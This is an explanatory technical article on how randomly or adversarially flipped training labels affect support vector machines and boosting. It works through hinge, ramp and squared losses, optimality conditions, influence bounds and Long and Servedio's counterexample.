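# Hinge Loss and Nonconvex Losses When Training Labels Are Flipped

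## What are flipped labels, and how is their damage measured?

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that already carry an answer, called a label. In binary classification, each label is one of two classes, such as spam or not spam. Some labels will be wrong. The simplest such error is a label flip, in which the label changes to the opposite class and the input stays the same. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) traces the standard model of random flips to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who proposed it in 1988.

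The support vector machine is a common test case because wrong training labels can greatly reduce this classifier's accuracy. Many researchers blame the hinge loss, the formula it minimises, and propose nonconvex losses instead. Whether these help depends a good deal on how the labels became wrong and on what counts as damage.

### Scores, margins and losses

A binary classifier computes a score f(x) from an input x and predicts +1 if the score is positive and -1 if it is negative. In a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each feature of the input and b is an offset. The points with score zero form the boundary between the two predicted classes, and for a linear classifier with two features this boundary is a straight line.

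The margin of an example is its label times its score, m = y·f(x). It is positive when the prediction agrees with the label, and for a given classifier it grows as the example gets further from the boundary on that side. For example, an email with score +5 and the label +1 for spam has a margin of 5. If someone flips the label, the margin becomes -5. With the classifier fixed, a flip changes only the sign of the margin, so its effect depends on how the loss at -m compares with the loss at m.

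A loss turns the margin into a penalty. Training means choosing w and b so that the average penalty over the training examples is small. The average stands in for the risk, the expected loss over the whole population from which the examples came. Three losses matter most:

- The 0-1 loss is 1 when m ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, so its average is simply the share of mistakes.
- The hinge loss is max(0, 1 - m). It falls in a straight line until m reaches 1 and is zero from there on.
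- The ramp loss follows the hinge loss up to a ceiling of 2 and is flat for every margin below -1. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, write it as one hinge minus another, max(0, 1 - m) - max(0, -1 - m).

| Margin m | Prediction | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | agrees with label, comfortably | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | agrees with label, narrowly | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
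| -0.5 | disagrees, narrowly | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| -5 | disagrees, by a wide gap | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The hinge and ramp losses differ only in the last row. When the label of the spam email flips, its 0-1 loss goes from 0 to 1, its ramp loss from 0 to 2 and its hinge loss from 0 to 6. Had the email's score been 50, the hinge loss after the flip would be 51 and the ramp loss still 2. The ramp loss is bounded, meaning it never exceeds a fixed value however wrong the prediction. The usual argument against the hinge loss is that it is unbounded. *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, attributes the hinge loss's sensitivity to outliers to its unbounded penalty. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the squared error (f(x) - y)² is also unbounded and grows faster than the hinge loss, yet training with it still works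 rather well under some kinds of flips, as an experiment below illustrates.

The ceiling varies between papers. Yang and colleagues leave it as a parameter of at least 1, while *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) sets it at 1, which makes the loss flat for every negative margin. The main theorem about random flips depends on the loss values at m and -m always adding up to the same constant, which happens only when the ceiling is 2.

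### Convexity and the support vector machine

The most direct way to make few mistakes is to minimise the 0-1 loss, but this is computationally hard. Cortes and Vapnik (1995) began from that aim in *Support-Vector Networks* and pointed out that finding the hyperplane with the fewest training errors is in general NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time. They instead measured how far each example falls short of a margin of 1. The sum of these shortfalls, each raised to a tiny power, is close to a count of errors. With a power of 1, the sum is the total hinge loss, which an efficient method can minimise.

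The hinge loss is tractable because it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. For example, the hinge loss is 6 at a margin of -5 and 0 at a margin of 1. At the midpoint, -2, it is 3, which equals the average of the two ends. The ramp loss is 2 and 0 at the same ends, but it is 2 at the midpoint, above the average of 1, so it is not convex. The 0-1 loss fails in the same way. For a linear classifier, each margin is a linear function of w and b, so the average hinge loss is also convex in w and b. Its graph is a single bowl, perhaps with a flat bottom, so a solver that can find no lower point nearby has found the lowest point anywhere. A nonconvex loss may have several separate valleys, and a solver can stop in a poor one.

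The soft-margin support vector machine chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 - yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where the sum runs over the training examples. The first term favours a small weight vector. Geometrically that means a wide strip between the places where the score is +1 and -1, since the strip's width is 2/‖w‖. (Textbooks often call this strip the margin too; it is a different quantity from the m of a single example.) Examples well outside the strip on their own side have no loss and do not affect the solution. The others, on its edge, inside it or on the wrong side, are the support vectors that give the method its name.

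The penalty parameter C sets how much the training losses count relative to the first term. With C = 1, an example at m = -5 adds 6 to the objective. With C = 1000 it adds 6,000, and the solver will use a much larger weight vector to reduce that. A large C therefore means weak regularisation, which does little to stop the classifier from following its training labels closely. *Support Vector Machines*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, gives the default as C = 1 and advises lowering it for noisy observations.

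A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns the dot product they would have after being mapped into a space with many more dimensions. The machine can then fit a flat boundary in that space without computing the mapped coordinates. This boundary may be curved in the original input space.

### Four ways for labels to go wrong

Under uniform noise, every label flips independently with the same probability, the noise rate η. Many papers call this symmetric noise or random classification noise. Typing errors come close to it, because a clerk who mistypes one record in fifty does so more or less regardless of what the record contains.

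Class-conditional noise has two rates, one for each true class. According to *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), it typically comes from systematic confusion between similar classes, as in crowdsourced image labelling. Volunteers sorting photographs of huskies and wolves, for example, might mislabel many huskies but hardly any wolves. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that both of these models ignore the properties of the individual example, so within a class, a blurred photograph is no more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

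Under input-dependent noise, the flip probability can vary with the input. The standard example is medical image diagnosis, where a faint shadow on a scan is mislabelled more often than an obvious one. Manwani and Sastry (2011) observe in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* that this model also covers data that nobody mislabelled. Suppose 70% of patients with a particular test result have a disease. The best available prediction for that result is "disease". If this prediction is treated as the correct label, the other 30% of patients have flipped labels, and the flip rate will differ for other test results. The same reasoning applies to any problem with overlapping classes.

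These three models are nested. Uniform noise is the special case of class-conditional noise in which the two rates are equal, and class-conditional noise is the special case of input-dependent noise in which the flip probability depends only on the class. Theorems about them nearly always require a limit on the rates. For uniform and input-dependent noise, the usual limit is a flip probability below one half at every input, because a label flipped with probability one half carries no information. For class-conditional noise, the two rates only need to add up to less than 1, so one of them may exceed one half.

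An adversary may also choose which labels to flip, within a budget, to do the most harm. For example, a group of users might report a competitor's newsletters as spam to mislead a filter that learns from such reports. Diochnos classes flips as noise if a random process picks the examples whose labels can go wrong, and as a poisoning attack if an adversary picks them. He also describes an intermediate case, malicious classification noise, in which a coin toss selects the example and an adversary then decides whether to flip its label. An adversary can do far more damage than random noise with the same number of flips. Among 1,000 examples, uniform noise at η = 0.1 flips about 100 labels, scattered roughly as the data are. An adversary with a budget of 100 can put every flip where it moves the boundary most.

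### Clean accuracy and noise tolerance

Clean accuracy is accuracy measured against correct labels. In studies of label noise, the classifier trains on flipped labels, but the researcher evaluates it on correct ones. Diochnos includes this difference in his definition of successful learning.

Testing on noisy labels distorts a classifier's measured error rate, and for uniform noise the distortion can be calculated exactly. Let R be the true error rate and η the probability that a label is flipped. The classifier disagrees with a noisy label if the label is intact and the classifier is wrong, which has probability (1 - η)R, or if the label is flipped and the classifier is right, which has probability η(1 - R). The measured error rate is the sum, η + (1 - 2η)R. At η = 0.2, a perfect classifier has a measured error rate of 20%, and one with a true error rate of 5% has a measured error rate of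 23%. The better classifier still has the lower measured rate, but the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three.

With class-conditional noise, even the ranking of two classifiers can be wrong. Suppose the classes are equally common, and 40% of positive labels flip while negative labels stay intact. Classifier A misclassifies 10% of the positives and no negatives, for a true error rate of 5%. Classifier B misclassifies 8% of the negatives and no positives, for a true error rate of 4%. Measured against the noisy labels, A's error rate is 21% and B's is 24%, so a researcher with only noisy test data would pick A, the worse classifier.

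Clean accuracy describes one trained classifier, but Manwani and Sastry define noise tolerance for a training method, by comparing two classifiers that the method would produce. Let f* be the function with the lowest expected loss on clean data, and f*_η the function with the lowest expected value of the same loss on data with flipped labels. The loss is noise-tolerant if f* and f*_η have the same clean accuracy, even if they are different functions. For example, when a linear classifier minimises squared error, uniform noise multiplies all its weights and its offset by 1 - 2η. At η = 0.3, every score shrinks to 0.4 of its former size but keeps its sign, so the predictions don't change.

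The definition assumes that the solver finds the global minimum, which is doubtful for a nonconvex loss. It also uses expected loss, which in effect assumes unlimited data. Ghosh and colleagues offer only what they call a plausibility argument that tolerance carries over approximately to finite samples. For the 0-1 loss, Diochnos proves a firmer result, a bound due to Angluin and Laird on how many examples suffice when one picks the best of a finite set of classifiers under uniform noise, provided the set contains a perfect one. When the noise rate η is known, the number grows as 1/(1 - 2η)². At η = 0.4 that is 25 times the number the same formula gives without noise, so even a tolerant loss may need much more data to reach the same accuracy.

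Tolerance also doesn't measure how accurate a method is. A program that ignores its training data and always predicts +1 is perfectly tolerant, but on balanced classes it is right only half the time. Manwani and Sastry's experiment on the Iris data, a classic set of flower measurements, gives a less extreme example. They merged two of the three species to get two classes that a linear boundary can separate. They then flipped training labels at random, ten times for each noise rate, and tested on the original labels. With no flips, least squares (the squared-error method) reached a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a support vector machine 98.7%. With 10% of labels flipped, least squares fell only to 92.5%, while the support vector machine fell to 93.4% but was still more accurate.

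Ghosh and colleagues suggest measuring the degree of tolerance by the size of such a drop in accuracy, and by that measure least squares is much more tolerant than the support vector machine. At 10% flips, the support vector machine was still about one point more accurate, though that gap is smaller than the variation between runs. Least squares was more accurate only at 20% flips, by 91.5% to 89.5%. The support vector machine in this comparison had C = 1000, the opposite of what scikit-learn recommends for noisy data, so part of its drop may come from that setting rather than the hinge loss.

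## How does a flipped label move a support vector machine's boundary?

In Manwani and Sastry's Iris experiment, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the support vector machine's clean accuracy by about five points but barely changed that of least squares. The conditions that hold at the minimum of the support vector machine's objective show how a wrong label affects the boundary.

### The pull of one training example

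At the minimum, no small change in w or b lowers the objective. The term ½‖w‖² has slope w, and the hinge loss has slope -1 for margins below 1 and slope 0 for margins above 1. Setting the total slope to zero gives

w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0,

where αᵢ is a weight that depends on the example's margin:

- αᵢ = C if the margin is below 1.
- αᵢ lies somewhere between 0 and C if the margin is exactly 1.
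- αᵢ = 0 if the margin is above 1.

Each example therefore adds a vector of length αᵢ‖xᵢ‖ to the weight vector, in the direction of xᵢ if its label is +1 and in the opposite direction if its label is -1. The second equation, which comes from the offset b, requires the examples labelled +1 to have the same total weight as those labelled -1. Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, prove a general version for convex losses with kernels, in which the slope of the loss at each example sets its weight.

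The spam email with score +5 has weight 0 while its label is correct, so deleting it would not change the boundary. Flipping its label raises its weight to C, the maximum. The correctly labelled emails around it still have weight 0, so they do not offset its effect on the boundary. Only examples at the edge of the strip can do that, because their weights can rise.

Suppose a support vector machine with C = 1 is trained on ten positive examples at x = 1 and ten negative ones at x = -1. It chooses w = 1 and b = 0, so the boundary is at 0. Another positive example is then added at x = 5, with its label flipped to -1. This example has a loss of 6 and contributes -5 to w, but the boundary stays at 0 because the weights of the other examples change. The combined weight of the ten positives rises from 0.5 to 3.5 and that of the ten negatives from 0.5 to 2.5, so w = 3.5 + 2.5 - 5 = 1, as before.

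However, each group of ten can supply a total weight of at most 10, and a flipped example that is far enough away uses all of it. The boundary stays where it is while the flipped example is at 18 or nearer. From 19 onwards, the minimum is at w = 0 and b = -1, and the machine predicts -1 for every input, so a single flipped label among 21 makes it misclassify every positive example.

### Is the unbounded penalty to blame?

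The position of the minimum depends on the slope of the loss, and the hinge loss has the same slope at a margin of -500 as at 0.9. In the example above, moving the flipped point from 5 to 18 raised its loss from 6 to 19 without shifting the boundary. Yet Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, call the standard machine "extremely fragile" to outliers and give the usual explanation, that the hinge loss is unbounded. They also write that the most misclassified samples significantly affect the classifier, but among inputs of equal length, the worst misclassified one pulls on the boundary no harder than one just inside the strip. Their own version of the optimisation problem, for a close relative of the standard machine, has the same kind of cap on each example's weight.

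The length of the input can grow without limit. With a kernel, the relevant length is √k(x, x), the length of the input's feature vector (its image in the larger space). For a linear kernel, this is the length of x. For the quadratic kernel (1 + x·x′)², an input of length 10 has a feature vector of length 101. For the Gaussian kernel exp(-γ‖x - x′‖²), every feature vector has length 1, and the kernel value falls quickly towards zero as two inputs move apart. If the machine in the example used a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, the twenty ordinary examples would all stay on their correct sides, whether the flipped one was at 19 or at 1,900.

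If a convex loss slopes downward at a margin of zero, it is at least as steep at every negative margin. An example deep in the wrong class therefore pulls on the boundary at least as hard as one lying on it. The ramp loss is nonconvex and flat at margins below -1, so a flipped example there exerts no pull.

But such examples have even more influence under squared error, and least squares still lost less accuracy on the Iris data. The influence of a single example therefore can't fully explain the effect of random flips.

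### How much can one bad example change?

Robust statistics, which studies bad observations, has two standard tools for measuring how an observation moves an estimate. John Tukey's sensitivity curve is n times the change in an estimate when one adds an nth observation at a chosen place. For the mean, it grows without limit as the added value grows, while for the median it levels off. Frank Hampel's influence function is the large-sample counterpart. To compute it, one mixes a small share ε of a single repeated observation into the population, divides the resulting change in the estimate by ε, and lets ε go to zero.

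Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, applied both tools to classifiers trained with convex losses, including support vector machines. They counted robustness among these methods' advantages, while Kanamori and colleagues say nearly the opposite. The book *Support Vector Machines* (Steinwart and Christmann, 2008) gives the theorems with proofs. Its objective is the average loss plus λ‖f‖², which matches the earlier formula when λ = 1/(2nC), except that it omits the offset.

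The first theorem requires a bounded, continuous kernel and a convex loss with two continuous derivatives. Under these conditions the influence function exists, and it depends on the bad example only through the product of the loss's slope at that example and the example's feature vector. Steinwart and Christmann illustrate this for logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel, at an input where one label has probability 0.982. If the added example has that label, the product is close to zero. If it has the other label, the effect is visible but smooth, bounded and limited to the area around the input.

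The hinge loss has a kink at 1, so this theorem doesn't cover it. A second theorem does, because it requires only a convex loss and a bounded, continuous kernel. If anything at all replaces a share ε of the population, the trained function moves by at most

2ε · K · S / λ,

where K is the greatest length of any feature vector and S is the steepest slope of the loss over the scores that the classifier can reach. For the hinge loss with a Gaussian kernel, K and S are both 1. It follows that the influence function is bounded wherever it exists. Christmann and Van Messem (2008), in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*, later used a different kind of derivative to deal with kinks directly, though for regression and under extra conditions on the data. They found the same two factors, slope and feature vector.

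For a single flip, the optimality conditions give a simpler bound. Suppose the classifier has no offset and the example had a margin above 1 before the flip. At the old minimum, the example's original loss had slope zero, and the flip adds a slope of C times the length of its feature vector. The term ½‖w‖² curves upwards at rate 1 in every direction, so the new minimum is at most C times that length from the old one. With a Gaussian kernel, every feature vector has length 1, so no score changes by more than C. At C = 1, every input that had a score above 1 keeps its prediction.

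These guarantees weaken quickly as the number of flips grows. With 1,000 examples and C = 1, λ is 0.0005, and for ε = 0.1 the second theorem bounds the function's movement by 400. But a result in Christmann and Steinwart's 2007 paper shows that the penalty on ‖f‖ alone keeps the length of f below about 45, whatever the labels. Two solutions can therefore be at most about 90 apart, so the theorem adds nothing at this noise rate. It also covers the squared and exponential losses, so its guarantee is not specific to the hinge loss.

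The theorem also doesn't apply to a linear kernel unless the inputs are bounded. Pixel values are bounded, but the flipped example at 19 shows what can happen without such a limit. The two conclusions about support vector machines differ partly because they use different measures of robustness. Kanamori and colleagues use the breakdown point, the largest share of contamination at which the trained classifier still carries information about the clean data. They note that convex losses are not robust by this measure, even though their influence functions can be bounded.

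### What random flips do to the average loss

Under uniform noise, a share η of the examples near any input have the wrong label. If this group of examples lies well inside its true class, the correctly labelled ones have weight 0 and the flipped ones have weight C. The group therefore pulls the wrong way with an average weight of ηC per example.

The expected loss gives the same result. Let m be an example's margin measured with its correct label. After uniform noise, its expected hinge loss is

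(1 - η) · max(0, 1 - m) + η · max(0, 1 + m).

When the margin m is below -1, the expected loss falls at rate 1 - η as m increases, where η is the probability that the label is flipped. Between -1 and 1, the hinge terms for the correct and flipped labels are both active, and the expected loss falls at rate 1 - 2η. Above 1, the correct label's term is zero and the flipped label's term still grows, so the expected loss rises at rate η.

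| Correct margin m | η = 0 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Flipped labels can give a confident correct answer a high expected hinge loss. At a flip rate of η = 0.3, a correct answer with margin 3 has an expected loss of 1.2, the same as a narrow mistake with margin -0.5. A correct answer with margin 5 has a higher expected loss than either.

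At every noise rate below one half, the best margin for any single example is still 1. A classifier flexible enough to set each input's score separately would give every example that margin and classify them all correctly. A linear classifier can't set scores separately, because its scores grow in proportion to distance from the boundary. If the inputs near the boundary have margin 1, those ten times as far away have margin 10. When labels are flipped, such large margins produce large hinge losses, and training may reduce those margins by misclassifying some of the inputs near the boundary.

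Squared error avoids this because it penalises large margins even when the labels are clean. Its expected value under uniform noise is m² - 2(1 - 2η)m + 1, a parabola with its lowest point at m = 1 - 2η instead of m = 1. Least squares therefore multiplies every score of a linear classifier by 1 - 2η and leaves its predictions unchanged.

### A worked example with three inputs

Manwani and Sastry show the failure with three inputs on a line. The inputs 5 and 10 belong to the negative class and 11 to the positive class, and each input is equally likely. The classifier is linear, with score wx + b and no penalty on w. Any boundary between 10 and 11 classifies all three correctly, and with clean labels the hinge loss can reach zero, for example at w = 2 and b = -21.

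With η = 0.3, the expected hinge loss is lowest at w = 1/3 and b = -8/3. This puts the boundary at 8, so the classifier gets the input 10 wrong. The table compares this solution with two others by their expected loss, averaged over the three inputs.

| w and b | Boundary | Margin at 5 | Margin at 10 | Margin at 11 | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and -21 | 10.5 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
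| 1/5 and -2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 0.84 |
| 1/3 and -8/3 | 8 | 1 | -2/3 | 1 | 0.82 |

The first classifier is correct on all three inputs, but its margin at the easy input, 5, is 11, which gives an expected loss of 3.6 there. A smaller w would reduce that loss, but it would also bring the scores at 10 and 11 close to zero, because these inputs are only one unit apart. The second row has the lowest overall expected loss achievable this way, with 10 exactly on the boundary. The last row has a slightly lower overall expected loss, with a margin of exactly 1 at both 5 and 11 and a moderate loss at 10.

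The slopes of the expected loss with respect to the margin show that this is the minimum. At 10, the slope is -0.4. At 5 and 11, the margin is at the kink, where any slope from -0.4 to 0.3 is allowed. Choosing 1/15 at 5 and -1/3 at 11 makes the total slope zero in both w and b, which is enough to establish a minimum because the problem is convex.

By the same calculation, the boundary at 10.5 remains optimal under the hinge loss until η reaches 1/8, when it ties with the boundary at 8. Above 1/8, the wrong boundary, at 8, has the lower loss. If the easy negative is L units to the left of 10, the threshold is 1/(L + 3). Moving that negative from 5 to -87 makes L equal to 97 and lowers the threshold to 1%, even though a more distant negative should make the problem no harder.

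Two other convex losses fail on the same data. Manwani and Sastry fix w at 1 and let only b vary. The boundary for the exponential loss, which the boosting method AdaBoost minimises, moves from 10.50 to 8.31 when η rises from 0 to 0.3. The boundary for the log loss of logistic regression moves only from 10.51 to 9.86, but this still misclassifies the input at 10. The ramp loss keeps all three inputs on their correct sides.

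### What the penalty parameter changes

A smaller C does not always make the machine more robust. C caps the weight of every example, and the bounds on the change in f shrink with it. Steinwart and Christmann point out that these bounds go to infinity as λ goes to zero, which corresponds to a very large C. But the scores also shrink when C is small, so a smaller change in f can still reverse a prediction.

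The effect is clearest with a Gaussian kernel. Suppose an example has a score of 1.5 and someone flips its label. If C = 1 and there is no offset, the bound above keeps its score at or above 0.5, so the machine still predicts the correct class. At C = 1000, the example's weight can rise until its score reaches -1. The boundary may then enclose a small region around the example where the machine predicts the wrong class. This is ordinary overfitting, and lowering C is a sensible remedy.

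When C is very small, every margin is below 1 and every example has weight C. Without an offset, w is then C times the sum of yᵢxᵢ, and reducing C further rescales the scores without changing any prediction. A flip reverses one example's contribution to the sum. Uniform noise at rate η multiplies the expected sum by 1 - 2η, so in this range the hinge loss tolerates such noise in the same way as squared error. The resulting classifier is crude because examples far from the boundary count as much as those near it, or more if their input vectors are longer.

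In the three-input example, neither a large nor a small C works. Suppose the training set has 100 copies of each input, and 30 of each 100 have flipped labels. With the usual penalty ½w², the boundary is at 8 for every C from about 0.0083 upwards, including scikit-learn's default of 1. As C falls below that value, the boundary moves right. It lies between 10 and 11 only when C is between about 0.0042 and 0.005. For smaller C it is beyond 11, and the machine predicts -1 for all three inputs.

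Someone with only noisy labels could still find the good range of C by comparing error rates, because uniform noise preserves the ranking of classifiers. A boundary between 10 and 11 has an error rate of 30% against the noisy labels, compared with about 43% for a boundary at 8. But a search over powers of ten, a common way to choose C, would try 0.001 and 0.01 and miss the range.

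## Can random flips alone ruin a classifier trained with a convex loss?

In Manwani and Sastry's three-input example, uniform noise above 12.5% caused the classifier trained with the hinge loss to misclassify one input. Random flips can do much more damage than this with most convex losses in common use. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that for each loss in a broad convex family and each noise rate, there is an easy data set on which the trained classifier gets half the examples wrong. They first presented the result at a conference in 2008.

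The paper is about boosting, which builds a classifier from many simple rules by giving each rule a weight and adding up the weighted outputs. AdaBoost, for example, chooses the weights by lowering the exponential loss step by step. A boosted classifier is a linear classifier whose features are the outputs of the rules, usually without an offset. The main theorem applies to any linear classifier of this kind.

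### What the theorem states

Long and Servedio define a convex potential as a convex loss that never rises as the margin grows, has a continuous derivative, slopes downwards at a margin of zero and approaches zero as the margin goes to infinity. The exponential loss and the log loss meet this definition. Squared error fails it because it rises for margins above 1, and the hinge loss fails it because of its kink at 1. Long and Servedio (2021) list the hinge loss among the excluded losses in *The perils of being unhinged*.

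By the theorem, for any convex potential and any noise rate η strictly between 0 and one half, there are a separation γ > 0 and a set of four examples, both of which may depend on the potential and η, for which minimising the loss fails. Some linear classifier gets all four examples right with separation γ, but every weight vector that minimises the expected loss under uniform noise at rate η gets two of them wrong.

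So the data set may depend on both the loss and the noise rate. For a given convex potential, every finite data set that a linear classifier can separate has a nonzero noise rate below which the minimiser makes no mistakes. This is because a correct weight vector can be scaled up until its average loss on clean labels is tiny. Flipping labels at rate η then adds at most η times a fixed number, which goes to zero as η does. But a classifier that gets even one example wrong has a loss on that example of at least the loss at margin zero, which doesn't shrink with η, so it can't be the minimiser when η is low enough. The theorem therefore only rules out a single noise rate that is safe for all separable data sets. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) wrongly summarises it as if one data set made every convex potential fail at every nonzero noise rate.

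Comparing minimisers with and without flips is also technically awkward, because the log and exponential losses have no minimum on separable clean data. Scaling up a correct weight vector always lowers these losses further. Long and Servedio show in their 2021 paper that a minimum exists once some labels flip, because large weights then produce high losses on the flipped examples.

### Four examples that defeat training

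All four examples have the label +1:

- (1, 0), which is far from the correct boundary.
- (γ, -γ), which occurs twice.
- (γ, 5γ), which Long and Servedio call the "puller".

The correct classifier predicts the sign of the first coordinate. With a weight vector (w₁, w₂), the far example scores w₁, each of the two middle examples scores γ(w₁ - w₂), and the puller scores γ(w₁ + 5w₂).

If w₂ = 0, every score is positive, but the far example's score is 1/γ times as large as each of the others. The other three reach a margin of 1 when w₁ = 1/γ, but a flipped copy of the far example then has a margin of -1/γ. At γ = 0.01, that copy's hinge loss is 101. A smaller w₁ avoids this loss but leaves the other three scores close to zero.

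Increasing w₂ raises the puller's score without changing the far example's loss, because the far example's second coordinate is zero. Each unit of w₂ adds 5γ to the puller's score and subtracts γ from the score of each of the middle two, so the total score rises by 3γ. Once w₂ is larger than w₁, the middle two have negative scores and the classifier misclassifies them.

For a general convex potential, Long and Servedio look for a minimum in the direction (1, 1 + γ), just past the point where the middle two change sides. They first choose the length of the weight vector so that the slope with respect to w₂ is zero, then vary γ. The slope with respect to w₁ changes continuously from one sign to the other, so at some γ both slopes are zero. Because the problem is convex, this point is a global minimum. The γ they find is always below 1/6.

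### The hinge loss on the same data

The theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss because of its kink, but the minimum of the hinge loss on these examples is easy to calculate. With γ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the expected loss under flips has slope -0.6 for margins between -1 and 1, measured against the correct label, and slope 0.2 for margins above 1. At a margin of exactly 1, any slope from -0.6 to 0.2 is allowed.

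The minimum is at w = (1, 1.8), where the middle two examples each have a score of -0.08. Slopes of 0.144 at the far example, -0.6 at each of the middle two and -0.24 at the puller are all allowed. Multiplying each slope by its input and adding gives zero in both coordinates, which confirms the minimum.

| Weight vector | Margin of (1, 0) | Margin of each (0.1, -0.1) | Margin of (0.1, 0.5) | Average expected loss |
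|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.850 |
| (5/3, 5/3) | 1.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.733 |
| (1, 1.8) | 1 | -0.08 | 1 | 0.724 |

The second row has the lowest loss possible without giving any example a negative score, and it leaves the middle two examples exactly on the boundary. The classifier in the first row gets every example right but has the highest loss. It disagrees with only 20% of the labels after flipping, while the minimiser in the last row disagrees with 50%. Counting disagreements would therefore still favour the better classifier, but training doesn't find it because it minimises a different loss.

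For other values of γ, the candidate solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = (1/γ - 1)/5, which keeps the far example and the puller at a margin of 1. The hinge loss fails if two conditions hold. First, w₂ exceeds w₁, which requires γ < 1/6. Second, the slope needed at the far example, 2.4γ(1 - 2η), is less than η, the steepest upward slope available there. If the needed slope is greater than η, the minimum moves to (1/γ, 0) and the classifier gets all four examples right.

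| Noise rate η | The hinge loss fails if γ is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 |
| 5% | 0.023 |
| 10% | 0.052 |
| 20% | 0.139 |
| 23% or more | 0.167 |

At 5% noise, the failure occurs only if the far example is more than 40 times as far from the correct boundary as the others. With γ = 0.1, it doesn't occur until about 16% of the labels flip. Long and Servedio leave open whether convex potentials can tolerate noise at rates that depend on γ. On this data set the hinge loss can, up to η = 2.4γ/(1 + 4.8γ), or about 2.4γ when γ is small.

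Least squares tolerates label noise but doesn't help here, because without an offset and with γ below 1/12, it misclassifies the middle two examples even when every label is correct.

The example depends on the missing offset. Since all four labels are positive, a classifier with an offset can predict +1 everywhere, as van Rooyen and colleagues point out in a footnote. We can fix this by adding each example's mirror image through the origin, with the label -1. Reversing the sign of the offset then swaps the losses of each example and its mirror image. The total loss stays the same, so by convexity the best offset is zero. The hinge loss again has its minimum at (1, 1.8), where the classifier gets half the examples wrong.

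Van Rooyen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier with the hinge loss on 800 samples from Long and Servedio's distribution, with no offset and almost no regularisation. Over 125 trials, its mean error against clean labels was zero without flips, 15% at η = 0.1 and 42% at η = 0.4. But they report γ = 1/2, and by the calculation above, a classifier trained at that separation should make no errors at any noise rate below one half. Either the reported value is wrong or something else, such as the solver, caused the errors, so the experiment only weakly supports the theory.

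### Does regularisation prevent the failure?

Long and Servedio examined two common ways to restrain a booster. The first is early stopping, ending training after a fixed number of rounds. In each round, their booster picks the weight for which the loss falls most steeply and sets it to its best value. Rotating the four examples about the origin also rotates the minimum, so Long and Servedio rotate the data until the bad minimum lies on an axis. They show that the loss initially falls most steeply along that axis. The booster therefore reaches the bad minimum in its first round and stays there, so no choice of stopping time helps.

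The second is L1 regularisation, here a limit B on the sum of the absolute weights. Long and Servedio use another data set, with positive examples at (2γ, -γ) and (-γ, 2γ), the first slightly more common than the second. Equal weights classify both correctly. But if B is fixed in advance and γ is small enough, every margin stays close to zero, where the loss is nearly linear. Raising the margin of an already correct example then lowers the loss as much as correcting a mistake does. The booster puts all its weight on the first coordinate and misclassifies the second example, giving an error rate that can be arbitrarily close to one half.

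The same calculation works with clean labels, so this second result is weaker evidence about label noise than it appears. Flips only multiply the slopes near zero by about 1 - 2η, which leaves their signs and order unchanged. The damage comes from a limit that is too tight for the scale of the data. Long and Servedio acknowledge that adapting the limit to the data might help, but they suspect it would not.

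On the original four examples, strong regularisation helps the hinge loss. At γ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, any L1 limit below 2 keeps all four scores positive. The support vector machine's penalty, ½‖w‖², has a similar effect. With 100 copies of each example, 20 of them flipped, and no offset, the support vector machine classifies the middle two correctly only when C is below about 0.056, so it fails at scikit-learn's default of 1. As C approaches zero, the weight vector points in the direction (1.3, 0.3), which classifies all four correctly. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the hinge loss is noise-tolerant at small enough C whenever the inputs are bounded, though in the three-input example the resulting classifier was bad.

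Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, limit the scores instead of the weights. Their method, RMBoost, maximises the average margin minus a penalty on the weights, while keeping every score between -½ and ½. No example can then have a very negative margin, and the problem remains convex. They prove a bound on how much RMBoost's error can exceed its error when trained on unlimited clean data. The bound grows with the share of flipped labels and with the distance between the weights learned in the two cases. It holds for finite samples and for any kind of flip, including deliberately chosen ones. However, that distance can be large, and the method's error may not be small even with clean training data.

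### Boosting experiments at 10% noise

The rules in the theorem's example output real numbers, but many boosters use rules that can only vote +1 or -1. Long and Servedio tested this case in an experiment with 21 features, each either +1 or -1. In a quarter of the examples, all 21 features equal the label. In another quarter, called "pullers", the first eleven equal the label and the last ten are its opposite. In the remaining half, called "penalizers", five of the first eleven and six of the last ten equal the label. A majority vote over all 21 features is always right, though often by a single vote, but a majority vote over only the first eleven gets every penalizer wrong.

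Long and Servedio generated 100 data sets of 4,000 examples, flipped each label with probability 0.1 and ran three boosting algorithms for 100 rounds each. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the log loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss is linear for negative margins. The majority vote would disagree with only about 10% of the labels after flipping.

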